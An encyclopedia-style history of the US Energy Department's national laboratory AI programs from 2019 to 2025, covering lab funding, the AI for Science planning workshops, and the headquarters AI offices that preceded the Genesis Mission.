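# Energy Department national laboratory AI programs before the Genesis Mission

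## The Energy Department, its laboratories and the terms needed

The US Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, funds more basic research in the physical sciences than any other federal agency, and owns 17 national laboratories. Between 2019 and 2025 it put together programs to apply artificial intelligence to science. DOE bought supercomputers that could train AI models, and its laboratories built their own models, worked with chip makers and AI companies, and tested commercial models for security risks. The Genesis Mission, a much more prominent effort, came at the end of that period, and how much of it was new depends on what the laboratories had already done.

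President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the mission is meant to speed up scientific discovery by training AI models on the government's scientific data and linking them to federal computers and research tools. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other participating agencies. The order aims to make American research and engineering twice as productive, with twice the impact, within ten years. The DOE's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) names Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, as the mission's leader. McKenzie (2025), a science policy reporter, noted that members of the administration were comparing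 the effort in scale to the Apollo program and to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb and from which DOE's laboratories descend.

### Why an energy department does AI research

The laboratories are older than the department. Los Alamos, where Manhattan Project scientists designed the atomic bomb, passed after the war to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency Congress created in 1946. The oil embargoes of the 1970s led Congress to abolish the commission and, in 1977, to combine its weapons and research work with several energy agencies in a single cabinet department. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) presents this history as a matter of energy policy, but this history also explains why the department designs nuclear warheads.

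The laboratories needed computers to design warheads. In a thermonuclear explosion, matter accelerates to millions of kilometers an hour, and nobody can calculate the result by hand. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *From Kilobytes to Petabytes in 50 Years* (2002) recounts that the founders of the second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, understood the need for computers before it opened in September 1952. At Los Alamos, a machine called MANIAC did the calculations behind the first hydrogen bomb, and in 1976 the laboratory installed the first Cray-1, which began a long line of commercial supercomputers. Both machines appear in the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing Platforms*.

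It is less clear how far the laboratories shaped the machines they bought. A scholarly history, *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, concludes that as customers and sponsors they did much to define a supercomputer as the fastest arithmetic machine that the technology of the day allows, but had comparatively little influence on specific designs. Weapons calculations also led them to favor mainstream machines over radically parallel ones, in which a great many processors work at once.

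That preference changed in the 1990s. While the United States could check a design by exploding a weapon underground, fairly simple computer codes were good enough. After the country stopped testing in 1992, the weapons laboratories had to judge an aging stockpile by simulation, backed by old test data and by experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In 1995 DOE started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to make this possible. Laboratory staff had calculated that they needed about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, roughly 10,000 times what they had, to begin moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulations. They aimed to reach that speed in about ten years.

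The supercomputer market was weak when ASCI began. Government orders had fallen after the Cold War, personal computers had taken over the industry, and specialist firms such as Thinking Machines were going bankrupt. ASCI connected thousands of ordinary commercial processors and paid companies for the research needed to make them work as one machine. ASCI Red passed one trillion operations a second in 1996, ASCI Purple reached 100 trillion in 2005, and Roadrunner passed one quadrillion in 2008. These milestones come from the program's own anniversary history, the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023). The history's broader claim that the program transformed the whole supercomputing industry deserves more caution than the dates do.

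A 1991 law on high-performance computing led to a program in DOE's Office of Science and then, in 1999, to an office called Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR). ASCR pays for separate supercomputers for civilian science, of the same class as those at the weapons laboratories, and opens them to researchers from universities and companies.

Training an AI model, like running a large simulation, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, split among many processors that exchange results quickly. When AI became useful to scientists, DOE already had the machines, the buildings and power supplies to run them, and staff who knew how to program them. It also had decades of experimental and simulation data to train on. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) says the department has been at the forefront of AI since the 1960s. This is only loosely true, because the strategy counts research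 in applied mathematics, computer science and scientific datasets that later proved useful to AI. The weapons programs bought their computers to run simulations, before there was a use for them in AI.

### Who runs the laboratories and who pays

DOE owns the laboratories, but universities, companies and nonprofit organizations operate all but one of them under long-term contracts. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, where the staff are federal employees. The contract arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the government wanted control of nuclear material along with the skills of academia and industry. The contractor-operated laboratories are legally classed as federally funded research and development centers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes as contractor-run organizations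 that meet a special long-term research need of a federal agency. In 2024 DOE as a whole had about 15,700 federal employees, while its laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites had more than 95,000 contractor employees.

Each laboratory has a steward, an office in Washington that oversees it. For Office of Science laboratories, yearly evaluations determine the contractor's fee and can earn it extra years on the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*.

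| Steward | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson Lab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia |
| Offices for energy technology and environmental cleanup | Idaho, National Energy Technology, National Renewable Energy, Savannah River |

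The Office of Science funds open research, which scientists can publish. Congress gave it $8.24 billion for fiscal year 2024, including $1.016 billion for ASCR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Its main computing centers are at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne in Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley in California. The NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that dates from 2000, is responsible for nuclear weapons, preventing their spread, and naval reactors. Much of the work at its three laboratories is classified, and it buys its own supercomputers. The NNSA and the Office of Science also cooperate, notably by buying machines jointly.

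Stewardship of a laboratory is separate from its funding, and a laboratory can work for several DOE programs and other agencies at once. Outside customers accounted for about $4.0 billion of the $23.7 billion in laboratory costs that DOE counted for fiscal year 2025. This structure makes it easy to start AI projects in many places but hard to make them work together. DOE's October 2025 AI strategy lists uneven adoption and "persistent data silos" among the remaining obstacles.

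Laboratories also fund some of their own ideas through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Each laboratory adds a percentage to the overhead it charges on nearly all its work, whoever the customer is, and its managers spend the proceeds on projects that their own scientists propose. DOE reviews every project and must agree to it before work starts, but headquarters does not choose the topics. The practice goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose leaders thought laboratories needed some freedom to keep good people and react quickly to new developments. DOE made it a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

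The sums are large. In fiscal year 2025 the laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects, or 4.25% of their cost base, as the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) sets out. The distribution is lopsided:

| Laboratory | LDRD spending, fiscal 2025 | Share of cost base | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $265.4 million | 5.48% | 536 |
| Los Alamos | $227.3 million | 5.54% | 443 |
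| Lawrence Livermore | $176.8 million | 5.92% | 247 |
| Oak Ridge | $65.4 million | 3.07% | 217 |
| Argonne | $34.2 million | 2.84% | 191 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | $29.3 million | 2.43% | 121 |

The three weapons laboratories spent two-thirds of the total. Livermore was close to the 6% ceiling reported by ExecutiveGov, a government news site, in its account of a federal audit. The rate has hardly changed in two decades. In fiscal year 2003, nine laboratories spent $347.3 million on LDRD, or 4.5% of their operating funds, according to *Federal Research*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

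These totals cover every field of science, so they don't measure AI spending. LDRD matters to the history of AI at the laboratories because it lets a team try an idea before any program in Washington has a budget line for it. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) argues that such early work often produces the technical evidence that later wins funding from headquarters.

### AI and computing terms

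In AI, a *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn the structure of a molecule into a predicted melting point, or the beginning of a sentence into a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers inside a model are its *parameters*, and large language models have billions or more. Scientists at the laboratories also use "model" for a program that solves the equations of physics step by step, which is more clearly called a "simulation". People write the equations in a simulation, whereas an AI model gets its parameters from data.

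Language models handle text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Developers can split other kinds of data, including DNA sequences and images, in a similar way. They usually measure the amount of data used to train a model in tokens.

*Training* sets a model's parameters. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, then repeats this a great many times. Training is the most energy-intensive part of developing a model (Das, 2024, *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*). *Inference* is running the finished model on new input. A single inference takes far less computing than training, but a model with many users performs inference all day.

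Foundation models come up often in DOE's work. Lowry (2025), in *DOE Should Develop AI-Based Foundation Models Fused with Traditional Computational Methods*, describes them as large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data. Developers can adapt one such model to many tasks without building a new one for each. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) acknowledges that definitions vary between research communities.

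A *surrogate model* approximates the results of a slow simulation. Scientists run the simulation many times, train the model on the inputs and results, and then use it to estimate the simulation's results for new inputs. The Department of Energy says that surrogates for simulations of fluid motion at the three weapons laboratories have run about 1,000 times faster than the originals. A designer can use a surrogate to scan thousands of options and save the full simulation for the most promising ones.

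A *floating-point operation* is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed, while FLOP can mean the total number of operations in a training run. An *exascale* computer performs at least 10^18 operations per second, measured using more precise numbers than most AI training needs.

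A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training data would then need 1.2 × 10^22 operations. A machine sustaining 10^18 operations a second would finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Real training runs sustain only a fraction of a machine's rated speed.

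Most of this arithmetic happens on *graphics processing units* (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. Engineers developed them for video games, which require computing the color and brightness of thousands of pixels at once. A GPU does many simple calculations at the same time, which suits both neural networks and physics, while an ordinary central processing unit is better at complicated tasks that must happen in order. A *node* is one computer within a supercomputer, with its own memory and usually several GPUs. A fast network joins thousands of nodes into one machine. DOE allocates computing time in *node-hours*, each equal to one node running for one hour.

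### Main steps, 2019 to November 2025

*Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance* (Crossan and Franco, 2025) traces the Genesis order to two White House documents from earlier in 2025. The steps inside the Energy Department (DOE) began in 2019.

- **2019:** DOE announces its first headquarters office for AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO).
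- **2021:** The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law.
- **2022:** Oak Ridge unveils Frontier, an exascale supercomputer.
- **August 2022:** The CHIPS and Science Act authorizes $67 billion for research and development but does not provide the money.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **December 2023:** The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) begins to coordinate DOE's AI work.
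- **June 2024:** Frontier and Argonne's Aurora rank first and second among the world's supercomputers.
- **2024:** DOE proposes a large AI program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST).
- **23 January 2025:** President Trump signs the order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
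- **September 2025:** DOE operates the world's three fastest supercomputers.
- **October 2025:** DOE publishes its Artificial Intelligence Strategy.
- **20 November 2025:** DOE announces a reorganization of its offices, as reported in Rigzone's *Trump Issues EO to Launch DOE Led Genesis Mission*.
- **24 November 2025:** President Trump launches the Genesis Mission.

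## How the department planned its AI research, 2019 to 2023

Large research programs at DOE usually start with meetings where scientists list what they could do with new tools. The organizers turn the list into a report, an advisory committee of outside experts reviews the idea, and the department asks Congress for money. DOE's planners took AI through the meetings, the report and the review in 2019 and 2020, but the department did not propose a large AI program until 2024. By then, the planners had held a second round of meetings because the technology had changed so much.

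### The exascale precedent

The planners deliberately repeated an approach that had worked in 2007, when the laboratories held town halls on what scientists could do with an exascale computer. The organizers of the AI meetings explained the connection to DOE's advisory committee in September 2019, in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Halls* (2019). Its first slide, "Why Are We Here?", traces a path from the 2007 meetings through more than ten later workshops, the committee's own involvement and a White House computing initiative to the program that paid for the exascale machines and their software. It also describes the AI meetings as a search for "the next big thing". In April 2020 Stevens, Taylor and colleagues wrote in *AI for Science*, a slide deck with the same title as the town hall report, that the AI series was "Modeled after the Exascale Series in 2007". So the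 organizers had a route to funding in mind from the start, although the exascale effort had been slow. Oak Ridge unveiled its exascale computer, Frontier, 15 years after the 2007 meetings.

Two smaller meetings had already addressed some of these topics. In January 2018, ASCR held a workshop on machine learning for science, which set research priorities such as building scientific knowledge into models and making the models' results easier to interpret. On 5 June 2019, the Office of Science brought together experts from 12 national laboratories and two other science agencies for a one-day roundtable on data. Their main worry was that much of the department's scientific data was poorly suited to AI.

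*Data and Models* (Fagnan, Nashed and colleagues, 2019), the roundtable's report, gave three reasons why existing AI tools often fit science badly. Developers had built them on images, sound, text and games, whereas a single physics experiment may combine readings from several kinds of detector, each with its own errors. Scientists also often want to find a single unusual event in a dataset, while most AI tools look for recurring patterns. And some instruments produce data so fast that a model has almost no time to respond. Researchers also had trouble finding and reusing one another's data, because many fields had no shared repositories or consistent labels. The participants wanted DOE to publish standard scientific datasets for AI developers to test their methods on, build software services that combine simulation with AI, and support theory on which models suit which data. DOE's AI strategy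 still described data silos as a problem in October 2025.

### The 2019 town halls

The four AI for Science town halls were much bigger. Associate laboratory directors Rick Stevens of Argonne, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge and Katherine Yelick of Lawrence Berkeley co-chaired them.

| Place | Dates in 2019 | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne, Illinois | 22–23 July | 357 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 20–21 August | 330 |
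| Berkeley, California | 11–12 September | 349, plus about 100 online |
| Washington, D.C. | 22–23 October | 273 |

People came from all 17 national laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities. The town hall report puts attendance at more than 1,000, while the advisory committee later wrote of over 1,300 scientists. The higher figure matches the total number of registrations, 1,309, which counts people twice if they registered for two meetings.

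Each meeting lasted about a day and a half. Participants spent one half-day in groups on scientific fields and another in groups on methods, software and hardware. Using the same template, each science group had to name a problem, explain why it mattered and what kind of AI it needed, estimate the data and computing, and decide whether it was a three-, five- or ten-year goal. The methods groups also had to answer the question "Why DOE?". Writers then condensed the results of the first three meetings into short summaries for participants in Washington to check and amend.

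The Department of Energy published the resulting report, *AI for Science*, in January 2020. Sixteen expert teams each wrote a chapter. Nine chapters cover uses of AI, from chemistry and fusion to the electricity grid, and the other seven cover what the AI would need, such as better mathematical foundations, data systems and chips.

### Three ten-year goals

The report's goals extend to 2030, so it is too early for a final judgment on them. By 2023, some of the faster simulations it called for existed, but experiments run by AI on its own were still mostly at the planning stage.

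The chemistry and materials team wanted what it called "autonomous-smart experiments". An AI system would propose a material, have it made and measured, and use the result to choose the next trial, while expert scientists supervised. The team gave the example of battery materials, where it took 14 years to get from the discovery of lithium manganese oxide to the later nickel-manganese-cobalt materials. The team estimated, without testing, that machine learning could cut such a search to less than five years.

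- *Data:* Databases already held the simulated properties of millions of simple materials. The team also wanted common formats and a full record of how each real sample was made. One microscope could produce several hundred terabytes in a single experiment.
- *Methods:* The system would use active learning, in which a model picks the experiment likely to teach it most. The models would also have to respect the laws of physics and estimate their own uncertainty.
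- *Computing:* Processors beside the instrument would analyze data as it arrived, with a direct link to supercomputers that could run simulations on demand.

In 2023 DOE's planners still listed faster discovery of materials as an outcome to expect from future work.

Participants at the Berkeley meeting called their goal for cosmology "Universe: The Movie". They wanted to use every available kind of observation to reconstruct the history of the visible universe from the Big Bang to today and predict its future. A successful reconstruction would narrow the possibilities for what dark energy and dark matter could be.

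- *Data:* The group expected about 100 petabytes from sky surveys. These would cover a region about 10 billion parsecs across (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) in detail as fine as 1 million parsecs. That is 10,000 steps along each side, or 10^12 cells in all.
- *Methods:* Surrogate models would work alongside conventional simulations of gravity and gas, and statistical methods would find which histories best fit the observations.
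- *Computing:* The search would take on the order of 100 simulations, each big enough to need an exascale machine.

DOE scientists achieved part of this by building surrogates that predict summary statistics, such as how strongly galaxies cluster, more than a billion times faster than full simulations. The movie would need surrogates that could replace an individual simulation, and those were still a future project in 2023.

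**Fusion.** A tokamak confines extremely hot gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field. The plasma can suddenly become unstable and damage the machine. The report's goal was for AI to predict the plasma's behavior and adjust the controls in real time, first in experiments and eventually in power plants.

- *Data:* Measurements would come from existing tokamaks and from ITER, the international fusion reactor. They needed consistent labels, which the report hoped software could add automatically.
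- *Methods:* Hybrid models would combine plasma theory with patterns learned from data.
- *Computing:* Supercomputers would run the simulations and train the models, and hardware at the tokamak would have to respond while an experiment was still running.

Researchers soon used the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge and Polaris at Argonne to train a surrogate model of an established plasma code. The surrogate ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original, which is fast enough in principle for real-time prediction. However, the planners wanted intensive further testing for machines like ITER, so the control goal remained unmet.

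### The advisory committee's review

The director of the Office of Science then asked the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), the outside experts who advise ASCR, to assess the opportunities and suggest a strategy. The director warned that AI for science might prove harder than people expected. ASCAC assigned the work to a subcommittee led by Tony Hey, a computer scientist at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain. At its first meeting, in February 2020, the subcommittee heard from the town hall organizers and from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

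ASCAC's *Subcommittee on AI/ML, Data-intensive Science and High-Performance Computing* (2020) mainly recommends a ten-year AI for Science initiative funded on the same scale as the exascale program. The report divides the work into applications, algorithms, software and hardware, and the initiative would start with research before moving on to development and deployment. Its other recommendations include a system to connect scientific instruments directly to AI computers, a graduate fellowship, and cooperation with other agencies and countries.

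The subcommittee argued that such a big program was needed because commercial AI was not enough. Scientific data is often sparse and unlabeled, it said, and scientists need models that obey physical laws and give reliable error estimates. This argument was reasonable in 2020, but it weakened within three years, when DOE's own planners noted that very large commercial models could adapt to new tasks with relatively little extra data, although scientists still needed reliable error estimates.

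ASCAC approved the report on 24 September 2020 without opposition, but its *Meeting Minutes* (2020) record some doubts. Thom Dunning, a committee member, pointed out that AI for science was much less clearly defined than exascale. This was a serious objection to copying the exascale model, because AI planners had no target comparable to the definite speed that exascale planners aimed at. Dunning also expected communication problems, because many of the scientists involved would know little about AI. He advised DOE to fund a few multidisciplinary projects before committing to a large program. Doug Kothe of Oak Ridge replied that the opening research phase could serve that purpose. Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, worried that AI filters at the instruments might throw away data containing new discoveries.

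The budget figures at the same meeting were modest. ASCR had $980 million for fiscal year 2020, and the administration requested $988 million for 2021, an increase of less than 1%. Even that was favorable treatment, since the request would have cut the Office of Science as a whole from $7.0 billion to $5.8 billion. Barbara Helland, who ran ASCR, told members that new initiatives would have to wait until Congress passed a budget. ASCR's budget had barely grown by fiscal year 2024, which left little room for a second program the size of exascale.

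Researchers did receive smaller sums. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* web page lists separate funding competitions on subjects such as reusable data, uncertainty in AI models, and decision support for complex systems. ASCR made six team awards for decision support in fiscal year 2020. This was close to what Dunning had advised, but the tight budget is a more likely explanation than caution.

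### How language models changed the agenda

In June, July and August 2022, the laboratories organized three more workshops, this time under both the Office of Science and the NNSA. The July workshop was at the University of California, Davis, and the August one was at Bowie State University in Maryland, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science and Security*. One Office of Science laboratory and one weapons laboratory organized each of these two. Berkeley Lab said the series was meant to choose research priorities and the "high-level investments" DOE would need to lead the world, over periods from one year to more than ten.

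The department needed a new round of planning because so much had changed since 2019. Stevens's 2024 slide deck, *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, lists the main changes: language models, image generators, predicted structures for a billion proteins, AI that writes code, many new AI chips and the first exascale machines.

The planners dropped the old arrangement by scientific field and organized the workshops around six uses of AI:

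- surrogate models for simulations
- foundation models for scientific knowledge
- design of materials, molecules and structures with chosen properties
- prediction and control of complex engineered systems, such as reactors and power grids
- robotic laboratories
- programming and software engineering

The Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), the report on the workshops, explains the change. In 2019, each field had seemed likely to make good progress by adopting AI in its own way. But many fields can share one foundation model, so it makes sense to pool data, computers and staff. The planners concluded that "grassroots" progress alone would leave the department behind, and called for several coordinated campaigns, each with hundreds of participants and about as large as the Exascale Computing Project.

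The planners also had new uses for AI in mind. When a nuclear weapon component fails, laboratory staff spend months searching design, manufacturing and test documents for the cause. The planners thought a language model could do much of the searching and summarizing. They hoped that a model trained on papers, laboratory notebooks and simulation results could compile everything known about a material or suggest untested hypotheses.

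The planners had already chosen foundation models as a theme, based on earlier systems, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after the last workshop. ChatGPT added urgency while they were writing, and they noted that it had reached 100 million users during that time.

DOE had led the development of scientific simulation for about 50 years, but companies were leading in AI, with far more money and a different kind of data. The planners argued that DOE still had the computers. They wrote that the first training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had taken months on an exascale-class system, and that Frontier and Aurora would together have nearly five times that system's capacity by late 2023. This comparison of whole machines overstates DOE's advantage, because DOE shares its machines among many research projects, while a company can use an entire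 system for one model for months.

### Planners with a stake in the plan

The people who wrote these plans worked for institutions that stood to receive much of the money. The 2019 co-chairs came from the three laboratories that run the Office of Science's main computing centers. All six members of the 2022 program committee were managers at national laboratories, three of them at weapons laboratories. Stevens served in both rounds.

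ASCAC's review was more independent, though not fully so. Only one of the subcommittee's 14 members worked at a DOE national laboratory, and another worked in the department's AI office. Ten were from universities, which could also expect grants from a large program. Hey (2020), in slides planning the subcommittee, had proposed members from the drug company GSK, Microsoft and Amazon, and perhaps one from Google DeepMind. None of those companies had a seat, although several gave presentations. The companies had interests of their own, but they were best placed to say which tools industry would build anyway.

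There are good reasons to let laboratories plan their own research. Few outsiders could estimate how much data an upgraded X-ray source will produce, or know how engineers investigate a failed warhead part, and companies had little reason to work on either problem. Wide participation also helps a proposal keep political support in Washington. In 2024, Stevens still cited input from more than 1,300 researchers when arguing for FASST, the large program DOE was then proposing. The same planning method had already led to the exascale machines.

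The planners were willing to report awkward facts, such as the poor state of DOE's data and the lead that companies had in AI, but they treated each as a reason to spend more. The town hall questions also favored more spending. Participants were asked what a "sustained push on AI" could achieve and, under "Why DOE?", how a project suited the department's strengths. The template had no question about whether a university or a company could do the job for less. In the 2023 report, every chapter on a DOE program area includes a section on the investment needed.

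This bias matters more for conclusions that are hard to check. The planners did fairly well on technical questions, such as whether a surrogate runs 5,000 times faster than the original code, which anyone can check. Their claims that DOE was uniquely placed to lead, and that the work needed a program as large as exascale, are much harder to check, and nobody without a stake in the answer seems to have tested them during the process.

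The slow pace of planning did more visible damage. Almost four years passed between the first town hall and the 2023 report, and by then the planners themselves thought the 2019 strategy was out of date. The exascale program could take 15 years of meetings, reviews and construction because its target stayed the same, but an AI plan that took even three years to reach a budget request was likely to describe the wrong technology.

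## The headquarters offices for AI, 2019 to 2025

While the laboratories were planning their research, DOE's leaders repeatedly changed which headquarters office was in charge of AI. They opened the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) in 2019, replaced it with the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) in 2023, revived the AITO name in 2025, and added an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum that November. Congress never gave the original AITO more than $2.5 million a year, and CET had no appropriation of its own. Most of the department's AI work did not need either office's approval.

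### The first AI office

Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced AITO on 6 September 2019, between the Oak Ridge and Berkeley town halls. The office reported to Paul Dabbar, the under secretary for science, and was part of DOE's response to President Trump's American AI Initiative, according to ASME's *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*. Perry said it would bring together DOE's existing work and help AI researchers access federal data, models and supercomputers. The White House Office of Management and Budget also gave AITO responsibility for "Department-wide guidance and oversight on AI" in its budget proposal for fiscal year 2021.

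Cheryl Ingstad became the first director of the Department of Energy's (DOE) Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office on 4 February 2020. She had led efforts to turn AI into products at 3M, the manufacturing company, and had earlier been a military intelligence officer, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cheryl Ingstad Takes Oath to Lead DOE AI Office* (2020). The office aimed to make DOE the government's lead agency for civilian uses of AI, according to the department's archived web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*.

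AITO's products were more modest. Three DOE employees built the AI Exchange, a database of the department's AI projects. In August 2020 AITO announced the First Five Consortium, a partnership to develop AI tools for firefighters and other emergency workers. It also wrote an AI Risk Management Playbook in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The playbook is an advisory guide to the risks of AI systems and possible ways to reduce them, and it gave no one the authority to stop a project.

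By late 2023 the database held more than 1,800 AI projects and 530 use cases (specific tasks for which some part of the department used AI). DOE had made more than 180 of the use cases public. The database was probably AITO's most useful product, because headquarters can't coordinate projects it doesn't know about. Fred Streitz, AITO's chief AI scientist, said in Federal News Network's *‘It’s going to touch everything’* that all the department's offices were already using AI to some extent.

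AITO's budget was much smaller than those of the programs it was supposed to guide. For fiscal year 2021, the administration asked for $5 million for AITO and $125 million for AI research in the Office of Science, according to McKenzie. Congress gave AITO $2.5 million, half the request, according to the Department of Energy's *Departmental Administration* (2022). The department's *Comparative Organization Summary* shows $1 million for each of the next two years. In fiscal year 2023, the Office of Science had $8.1 billion. AITO's budget that year was less than $560 per project in its database.

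In November 2021, DOE's inspector general found that the department's AI efforts were largely uncoordinated and had to compete for money with other priorities such as quantum technology, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2023) later found "little enterprise level clarity" about the rules and methods that should govern AI across the department. Investments seemed to belong to particular programs and sites, and many plans had broad goals but no clear steps for reaching them. This made it hard to tell whether the department was making progress.

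These findings are about management and don't show that the science suffered. The inspector general gave no examples of laboratories duplicating each other's AI projects, and scientists at a laboratory may be better than headquarters at choosing projects. The missing roadmap is harder to excuse, since AITO had existed for four years and its main job was to coordinate.

### The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies

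In November 2023, the inspector general still expected the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) to move into the Office of Science and hire more people, but DOE dissolved it within weeks. A spokesperson confirmed in FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups* that much of AITO's work went to the Office of Science and to the chief information officer, who manages the department's computer systems. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had directed DOE to create an office to coordinate its work on critical and emerging technologies. That office, the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET), opened on 12 December.

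Its director, Helena Fu, had been a senior technology and security official at the White House National Security Council. Fu also became DOE's chief AI officer. Besides AI, the office covered biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors. *The US has a new plan for wielding AI* (McDonnell, 2023) reported that Fu's job was to coordinate resources scattered across the department. Fu's early priorities included AI for fusion power, more energy-efficient supercomputers, easier access to DOE's scientific data, and testing AI models for security weaknesses, which the executive order had also assigned to DOE. Fu did not want the department to regulate AI and expected it to pass any problems it found to other agencies.

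In a late 2024 interview with the energy news outlet Latitude Media, Fu described CET as an outgrowth of AITO that covered more technologies. CET's job was broader, as Fu said, and its position was also stronger than AITO's, because a presidential order required it to exist and its director was also the official responsible for AI across the department. In its first year, CET produced a report on how AI could help plan and operate the electricity grid, and it promoted FASST.

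The Department of Energy's *Critical and Emerging Technology (CET)* (2025) shows zero appropriations for the office in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so other parts of the department must have paid for its work. For 2026, DOE requested $2 million and six federal employees. Staff on loan from programs and laboratories would support them. A quarter of the money would have gone to desktop computing and other shared services.

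President-elect Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, which put CET's future in doubt, but the office survived the change of administration. In October 2025 it was still helping to run DOE's AI Governance Board, which the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) calls its main forum for coordinating AI. The deputy secretary chaired the board, the chief AI officer was vice-chair, and CET's director prepared its business and recorded its decisions.

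### Coordinating without control of the money

Congress provides most of DOE's money to individual programs, which pass much of it to the laboratories through contracts. About 90% of the department's budget goes to contractors at laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites. The laboratories also choose their own LDRD projects. An AI office outside this funding chain has little say over which projects start or stop.

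The amounts each office received make the problem clear:

| Office | Appropriations from Congress | Requests by the administration |
|---|---|---|
| AITO, first version | $2.5 million for 2021; $1 million each for 2022 and 2023 | $5 million for 2021; $2.6 million for 2023; none for 2024 |
| CET | None for 2024 or 2025 | $2 million for 2026 |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | None for 2026 | $1.2 billion for 2027 |

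Program offices had far more money for AI. In fiscal year 2025, ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy research, had $117.5 million for AI projects, and the office that protects energy systems from cyberattacks had $33.5 million, according to *Crosscuts*, a Department of Energy budget table that counts AI spending across the department.

A small office could still survey AI work across the department, publish advice, bring people together, and represent the department to the White House and to companies. It could also propose a bigger program, as CET did with FASST, and try to persuade others to fund it. The Governance Board had a potentially more important job because it was supposed to recommend a single annual budget request for AI across the department. That could have given headquarters some influence over spending, but the board could only make recommendations, and its rules required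 just one meeting a year.

All of the board's members had to be federal employees, which excluded the staff of every laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Laboratory experts could advise the board individually, but they could not take part in its decisions or attend regularly, because DOE wanted to avoid seeming to favor particular outside organizations. The people who built most of the department's AI had no vote on the board that governed it, although they could join lower-level working groups.

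Headquarters had more power over AI in the department's own operations. The chief information officer reviews plans to buy information technology, including AI. If an office can't apply the required safeguards to a use of AI that federal rules class as high-impact, the chief AI officer can grant a waiver or end the use. This oversight depends partly on offices reporting their own projects. DOE has compiled an inventory of AI uses every year since 2021, and staff from CET and the chief information officer's office checked the entries before sending them to the White House.

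Some delays came from outside the department. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) examined 13 legal requirements for using AI in intelligence work and found that DOE's intelligence office had met only one. Eleven others depended on action by the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all US intelligence agencies. The last, a report to Congress due in June 2023, was DOE's own responsibility, and the office had not submitted it when the auditors did their work in 2024.

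In December 2025 the inspector general again found that DOE lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI, as MeriTalk reported. In the same review, officials said that sites resisted cybersecurity requirements they saw as "unfunded mandates" and adopted their own local solutions. An AI office that sets rules without funding them could meet similar resistance.

### The Scientific Superintelligence Lab

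The AITO name returned in 2025 with a different purpose. The new Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page describes its mission as setting up a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". People usually use *superintelligence* to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the projects on the page are more ordinary:

- **Data:** collect and clean data from all 17 laboratories, and change how experiments record results so that the collection stays up to date.
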